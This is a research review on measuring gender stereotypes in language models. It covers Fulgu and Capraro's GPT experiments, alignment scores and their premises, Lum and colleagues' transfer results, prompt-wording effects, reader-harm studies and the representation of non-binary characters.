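Some older models appeared to reverse stereotypes. In *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o sentences in the style of a schoolchild, with spelling mistakes, and asked for the name, age and gender of a possible writer. The sentences came in pairs, such as one about wanting to be a nurse and one about wanting to be a firefighter. GPT-3.5 attributed every sentence about wanting to be a firefighter to a girl. It even chose a girl in nine out of ten tries when the child had drawn a self-portrait as a boy. When the researchers asked about these nine answers, it cited diversity for five.

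The table gives the share of girls among the writers, calculated from the published results for the 17 pairs that don't state the child's gender. A non-binary writer counts as half.

| Model | Feminine sentences | Masculine sentences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 94% | 58% | 36 points |
| GPT-4 | 95% | 37% | 58 points |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 25% | 72 points |

Fulgu and Capraro emphasize the asymmetry between the first two columns: the models often attributed masculine sentences to girls but almost never attributed feminine sentences to boys. The last column shows that all three models still chose girls more often for feminine sentences than for masculine ones, so the traditional association was present but partly hidden by a default preference for girls. As that preference weakened in the later models, the association doubled in strength. GPT-4o made every future firefighter a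 boy. Since no people did the task, the study cannot show whether 72 points is more or less than the human difference.

The same researchers asked GPT-4 how acceptable various acts would be if they prevented a nuclear apocalypse, on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-4 rated harassing a woman 1 in all 50 tries, while its ratings for harassing a man averaged 3.34. For torture, the victim's gender made little difference. In another scenario, a bomb disposal expert had to injure an innocent person to stop an explosion. Dolan (2026) reports in *Efforts to make AI inclusive accidentally create bizarre new gender biases* that GPT-4's average approval was 6.4 when a woman injured a man and 1.75 when a man injured a woman. When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly to rank the acts by severity, it put harassment last and wrote that gender did not matter.

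These answers favor women, but they don't clearly reverse a stereotype, because the idea that women need special protection is itself traditional. Fulgu and Capraro suspect the cause is later training on people's judgments of answers, which developers also use to make models more inclusive. But they did not compare versions from before and after this training, and a model's mention of diversity is weak evidence of why it gave an answer. Capraro told Dolan in 2026 that the paper should not be read as a claim about today's models.

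### Why the comparisons disagree

Much of the conflict comes from the answer format. When a model must choose between "man" and "woman", consistent answers push its score towards 0% or 100%, but on a seven-point scale it can answer consistently and stay near the middle. The same model could therefore look more stereotyped than people in Dai and colleagues' experiment and less stereotyped than people in Wan and colleagues' study of physical descriptions, even if its associations were the same in both. Results also differ between direct answers and longer generated texts, which matched human surveys less well in both Ostrow and Lopez's experiment and the study of everyday tasks.

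The comparison also depends on what people were asked. Dai and colleagues asked participants for their own judgment, which gave them a reason to hide a stereotype or correct for it. The raters of physical descriptions estimated what "someone" would say, so they could report a stereotype without endorsing it. The second wording probably makes people look more stereotyped, and models less so by comparison. Free association also produced strong human stereotypes, and it leaves people little time to correct themselves.

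No result holds for models in general. On the same physical descriptions, the best model's correlation with people was almost four times the worst model's. Models from the same company can also differ widely. In the animal stories, 40% of GPT-4o's characters were male, compared with 65% of GPT-5.1's. The authors consider later training a likely reason, though they cannot rule out differences in the original training text.

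Such training can weaken a stereotype in the answers, hide it behind a preference for the other gender or make a model avoid the subject. In the study of physical descriptions, some models refused to link a description to a gender, mostly when asked about non-binary people. Some refused by giving the lowest rating, which a program that reads only the number would record as a very weak association. Most refusals came from Gemini 3 Flash and from open models trained to follow instructions, while the base versions of those open models rarely refused.

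The effects of language and the choice of participants are harder to separate. In Dai and colleagues' first experiment, the models chose "woman" more often in English than in Chinese for every kind of empathy, while Western and Chinese adults differed clearly only on sharing emotions. But the experiment tested the same models in both languages and different groups of people. The human data in the other comparisons came from American raters, mostly native English speakers and readers of an online magazine. A model that exaggerates one group's stereotypes may understate another's, so a slope applies only to the population used in the comparison.

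A single study could resolve much of this by testing the same people and models on one list of traits and their opposites in three formats: a forced choice, a rating scale and a short story. If a model's slope was above 1 only in the forced choices, the format would be the likely cause. If it was above 1 in all three, the model's stereotypes would be stronger than the participants'.

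## What an alignment score does and does not show about bias

An alignment score describes a set of texts. The claim that a model is biased in a way that matters goes further, because it also concerns the people who use the model and what its text should be like. Getting from the score to that claim takes five premises:

1. The reference key records stereotypes that people hold.
2. The measure detects those stereotypes in the text.
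3. Stereotyped text departs from a standard that text should meet.
4. The result carries over from the test to real use.
5. The text harms people.

Doubts about each premise add up. If the five premises were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, there would be only about a 33% chance that all five were true.

Better research can largely secure the first two. Researchers can drop doubtful entries such as resilience from the key and check word counts against readers' judgments, which supported the counts for communion but not for agency. Repeating the same test shows only whether its results are consistent. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, bring to fairness research the distinction between reliability, which is giving consistent results, and validity, which is capturing what a measure is supposed to capture. Benosman (2025), in *Designing Psychometric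 Measures for LLMs*, gave GPT-4o three tests of racial bias. Each test gave nearly the same results when repeated, with correlations of 0.86 to 1, but in preliminary results the tests correlated with one another at less than 0.25, so they can't all be good measures of the same bias.

### Which standard should the text meet?

A measure of bias needs a stated purpose, and many lack one. Blodgett et al. (2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology for *Language (Technology) is Power* and found that their motivations were often vague and inconsistent. They ask researchers to explain which behavior is harmful, in what ways, to whom and why. The worry that stories about gossiping girls will shape what children expect of girls answers part of this, but researchers would still have to decide what mix of characters would be acceptable.

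The prompts also don't specify whether the text should show the world as it is or as it should be. A request for a story about a reckless person, for example, leaves this open. Alignment scores are therefore tests of associations, which *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) distinguishes from tests of facts, such as which occupations employ mostly women, and tests of values, such as who should get a loan.

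Suppose that 55% of reckless people are men and a model writes 100 stories about recklessness. The stories should have about 50 male characters if the goal is equal treatment and about 55 if the goal is accuracy. If the goal is creative freedom, no particular number is required.

Muthukumarana and colleagues argue that when a child's interests are unknown, changing the child's gender should not systematically restrict the capabilities, activities or roles in the stories. This is a form of equal treatment, which Wang and colleagues object to as a general rule because fairness sometimes requires treating groups differently. For example, the compulsory military draft in the United States applies only to men, and an employer that bans headgear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. Yet 32 of the 37 fairness benchmarks that Wang and colleagues reviewed rewarded models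 for treating all groups alike.

This objection is convincing for questions about law, medicine or history, but weak for an invented character whom the user has described only as reckless. No fact about the character makes one gender more appropriate. A model can treat such characters alike and still account for real differences elsewhere. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) tested ten models on questions where group differences matter. The models did better when they had to identify the relevant differences before deciding, which suggests that they can often identify the differences but default to equal treatment as a shortcut.

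Accuracy is harder to use as a standard for character traits. The reference key records people's beliefs about gender, so a model that matched it exactly would probably exaggerate the real differences. Accuracy also has to be judged by proportions across many stories, while a parent usually asks for one at a time. If one gender made up 55% of the people with a trait, a model that always chose the likelier gender would choose it 100% of the time, even though each choice was the best guess. The accuracy defense therefore only covers a model whose associations are about as strong as the real differences, which an alignment score can't show.

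Fiction may depict sexist people and societies, sometimes to criticize them. A story in which boys mock another boy for crying may contain the same gendered words whether it criticizes the mockery or approves of it. Creative freedom is therefore a good reason not to condemn single stories or refuse a user who asks for one about a 1950s housewife. It is a weaker defense of a pattern across 148,000 stories whose prompts left gender open, because no author chose that pattern to make a point and no user asked for it.

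When a prompt leaves gender open, the most defensible default is to treat genders equally across many stories. By this standard, the ideal alignment score is the chance level.

### Does the result carry over to real use?

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025), which the bedtime-story researchers cited, is the most direct test of whether short bias tests predict bias in longer, more realistic text. The short test gave a model the beginning of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and compared the probabilities of male and female words coming next. The realistic tasks were to write a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a given occupation, a profile of a fictional software user, and an exercise for people learning English. All used the same 40 occupations, half with a female majority and half with a male one.

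The researchers calculated three scores for each task:

neutrality = average of |male share − female share|

skew = average of (male share − female share)

stereotype = average of (stereotypical share − counter-stereotypical share)

Skew measures a default preference for one gender, and the stereotype score is the closest to an alignment score. The table shows how closely the models' ranking on the short test matched their ranking on each realistic task, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

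| Realistic task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The nine correlations average 0.12, and none is statistically significant. Someone who used the short test to pick the least biased model would have chosen the wrong one for every realistic task, whichever score they used.

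Lum and colleagues' results are a good reason to distrust rankings of models based on short tests, but they don't show that a bias found in a short test disappears in longer text. The evidence is limited because only seven models had results on both kinds of task. With so few models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The correlations also compare only the order of the models, and all seven could favor stereotypes on every task while their order changed from one task to the next.

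An alignment score based on stories partly avoids the problem because it uses longer text. But results on the realistic tasks barely predicted one another either. Across nine models, the average correlation was 0.04 between bedtime stories and user profiles, 0.06 between bedtime stories and English exercises, and 0.18 between profiles and exercises. A model's score on children's stories may therefore be a poor predictor of bias in its recommendation letters. The study covered occupations and older models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4, so the correlations could differ for character traits in current models.

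Wording also limits what a score shows, since users phrase their requests in many ways and a researcher tests only a few. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes, putting each question in five equivalent ways. For 17.1% of model-stereotype pairs, at least one wording changed the answer.

Some of those changes would have happened anyway, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Answers changed in 10.5% of cases across three different wordings and in 6.3% across three identical repeats, so the wording itself had a modest effect. Changing the type of task had a larger effect, with 9 of the 28 pairs of models swapping places in at least one of four formats. Only 20 of the 200 stereotypes were specifically about gender, so the percentages may differ for gender alone.

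*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) gives an example in which a girl finds her math class too easy and a boy is afraid of failing. Asked who is bad at math, Google's Gemma 3 12B chose "undetermined" in a multiple-choice question but answered "The boy" in free text. On a rating scale, it strongly disagreed that the boy was bad at math. Llama 3.1 8B chose the girl in the multiple-choice question but answered "Neither of them" in free text. Across the experiment, changing the answer format sometimes reversed the ranking of the three small models tested.

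The direction of a bias can be more stable than its size. In *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a question-answering test for Bangladesh, the English bias score of GPT-4.1 mini ranged from 0.26 to 0.48 across three wordings. All the models' scores were positive under every wording, although one model went from least to most biased in Bangla. These results support claims about the direction of a bias more than claims about which model is most biased. The direction may still change in other tests, since Gao and Kreiss reversed some published results with small changes to the prompts.

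Researchers can reduce the error from relying on one prompt without collecting more text. When Gan and colleagues drew 200 answers from a single prompt template, the bias score differed from the score across all their templates by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Drawing the 200 answers at random from the full range of prompts reduced the error to 1.9 points and the share of model pairs ranked in the wrong order from 21% to 5%. An alignment study could likewise replace 100 stories from one prompt with two stories from each of 50 prompts. Few parents ask for a story about someone "overbearing", so the prompts should include requests that people really make.

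### What is known about effects on readers

Researchers know much more about what models write than about how it affects people, as In-Mind points out. The people who rated the stories for Masoudian and colleagues, for example, did not report whether a story changed their beliefs or upset them.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, separated these two kinds of harm in experiments on image search. They asked 600 people to imagine that a page of search results was their own photo album. On some pages, a search for "oven" wrongly returned pictures of women. On others, the errors went against the stereotype (men for "oven") or involved no stereotype (women for "bowl"). The participants then answered questions about their beliefs and attitudes, and wrote labels and captions for other pictures. The researchers found no significant effect of the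 stereotypical errors on beliefs, attitudes or behavior.

Another 100 participants did rate stereotypical errors as more harmful to them personally than neutral ones, by 0.62 points on a scale from 0 to 9. The difference was 1.06 points for women and a statistically insignificant 0.18 for men. In a further experiment with 300 people and more objects, women were more upset by errors that fit a stereotype than by those that broke one, while the opposite was true of men. Reactions were especially strong when the search wrongly attributed objects that people wear, such as lipstick, to men.

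How harmful readers find a text is therefore an imperfect guide to what a model should write. If developers avoided whatever upset readers most, they might remove mentions of boys who wear dresses along with mentions of girls who gossip. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the men's reactions reflect anxiety about masculinity or hostility to transgender people, and that developers should give such reactions less weight. User preferences raise the same problem. In-Mind describes a system that recommends college majors, where users preferred the gender-biased version to the balanced one.

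The experiment measured no effect on beliefs, but it could have missed one. With about 200 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.3 standard deviations or more. It also tested only one brief exposure, and the researchers suspect that the effects of stereotypes build up over years. Their explanation is plausible, but it isn't evidence that such an effect exists.

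Other experiments with images did find effects. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024), participants looked at six AI-generated pictures of people. Those who saw a more inclusive set then gave less biased answers than people who had seen no pictures. Telling participants that an artist had made the pictures did not significantly change the results. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* reports five experiments with 2,994 American adults. People chose a stereotypical picture more often when the researchers offered more of them. Making people aware of the stereotypes changed their choices only when they considered the stereotype harmful.

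For text, In-Mind cites a 2026 experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on societal issues. In-Mind also reports that users struggle to notice bias even after a warning. This shows that AI text can influence opinions, but the experiment tested help with writing arguments about public issues, not whether listening to stories changes expectations about girls.

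None of these experiments measured whether AI-written stories harm children, which is the usual concern in studies of children's stories. A direct test would randomly assign families to stereotyped or balanced bedtime stories for several months, then ask the children who is likely to be brave, caring or good at math. Harm to children's beliefs is a reasonable concern, but no one has yet tested for it this way.

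One can also reject stereotyped stories without assuming that they change what girls believe. Someone may think it unfair that girls get fewer adventures in them, just as an unequal share of playground time would be unfair even if no child minded. This argument depends entirely on the standard of equal treatment, so more psychological data would not settle it.

### Four imagined models

Even if all five premises held, the size of the score could mislead. As an example, we can take four invented models and an ideal test that has a sound key of 12 male and 12 female attributes, a well-matched baseline and exactly one character per story.

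- The mirror model follows human stereotypes. Men are 70% of the characters for every male attribute and 30% for every female one.
- The men-only model writes about brave men, caring men and gossiping men, but never about women.
- The reversed model makes 70% of its caring characters men and 70% of its reckless characters women, and does the same for every other attribute.
- The bland model writes about women and men equally often, but everyone is kind and capable, even when the prompt asks for someone reckless.

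The table shows their results when the program checks each story against the baseline average.

| Model | Alignment score | Double difference | Average gender gap | Shows the requested attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 70% | +0.80 | 0 | Yes |
| Men-only | 50% | 0 | +1 | Yes |
| Reversed | 30% | −0.80 | 0 | Yes |
| Bland | 50% | 0 | 0 | No |

All of the men-only model's stories have the same gap as its baseline, so none of them shows a shift. The model scores 50% if a story with no shift counts as half a match, and 0% if it counts as a mismatch.

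The reversed model ties traits to gender just as tightly as the mirror model does, yet if a low score is good, it is better than both the mirror and bland models. One could defend it as a counterweight to the stereotypes children meet elsewhere, and the experiment with inclusive pictures gives that idea some support. But this would be an argument for deliberately unequal stories, and the 30% figure is not evidence for it.

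If a score near 50% is good, the men-only and bland models tie for first place. A model with equal numbers of caring boys, caring girls, reckless boys and reckless girls would also score 50%. This model comes closest to equal treatment, but the score cannot distinguish it from one that leaves out women or one that leaves out character. If a high score is good because it shows realism, the mirror model ranks first, although one cannot tell from the score whether its 70% matches real behavior.

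Real models come close to some of these cases. R1-7B, which had the lowest alignment score in StereoBias-Stories, often failed to show the requested attribute, and Mistral Medium made nearly all its gendered animals male.

An average score can also fall without the underlying associations getting weaker. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, translated English stereotype tests into seven languages and gave them to ten models. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, the average score was 0.536 in English and 0.506 in Hindi. But across the seven languages, the scores of single items remained about as far from 0.5 as in English, while the items that leaned towards the stereotype changed. An item's English score correlated at only 0.23 with its translated score, compared with 0.48 when Kumar reworded the item in English. The lower average may therefore mean only that more of the preferences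 for and against the stereotype canceled out.

Three further measures distinguish the imagined models. The average gender gap identifies the men-only model, an unsigned score shows that the reversed model has strong associations, and a check that the text contains the requested attribute identifies the bland model.

Avoiding gender altogether is another form of blandness. *Neutrality Bites* links this avoidance to the scarcity of female animals, and recommends training models to distribute roles more evenly instead of suppressing gendered language. The study's figures suggest that the effect of neutral wording depends on the model, so it doesn't by itself explain why female characters are so rare. The small open model OLMo 3 left 85% of its animals without a gender, more than any other model, but 22% of the rest were female. GPT-5.1 left only 33% without a gender, and fewer than 3% of the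 rest were female.

### People outside the two categories

The gender gap does not account for non-binary people. A story about Alex, who uses "they", contains no gendered words and is excluded from the calculation. If the story mentions Alex's mother, it counts as entirely female. Counting "they" as a third category would not solve this, because the word can refer to a non-binary person, a person of unstated gender or several people. Gao and Kreiss found that models use "they" more often when a prompt draws attention to gender, so a higher count may be an effect of the test.

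Most of the surveys behind the reference keys also compare only women with men. Ostrow and Lopez collected some of the missing evidence by asking 97 people how society views seven groups. The words that participants gave most often for non-binary people were "confused", "weird", "brave", "lost" and "weak". GPT-3.5 produced kinder words, such as "inclusive", "empathetic" and "courageous".

The stories were less positive. In one, a non-binary character "often felt misunderstood", and "whispers and sideways glances" followed them. All three models in the study, which were from 2024 or earlier, often used words about struggle when writing about non-binary, bisexual and lesbian people. A list of trait words could miss this, because a character can be brave and empathetic in a story that is almost entirely about rejection.

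Stories in which non-binary characters face hostility have some basis in fact, since many non-binary people do face it. But a model that writes about them mainly as victims gives readers few non-binary characters in other roles, such as detectives, bakers or dragon tamers. Describing a character as non-binary should not restrict what the character gets to do, which extends the principle that Muthukumarana and colleagues apply to daughters and sons.

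To test this, researchers would need to name the group in the prompt, compare plots and roles as well as traits, and use a reference that includes non-binary people's own views. Only 2% of Ostrow and Lopez's participants, or about two people, were non-binary, so the survey mostly records how women and men think society sees them.
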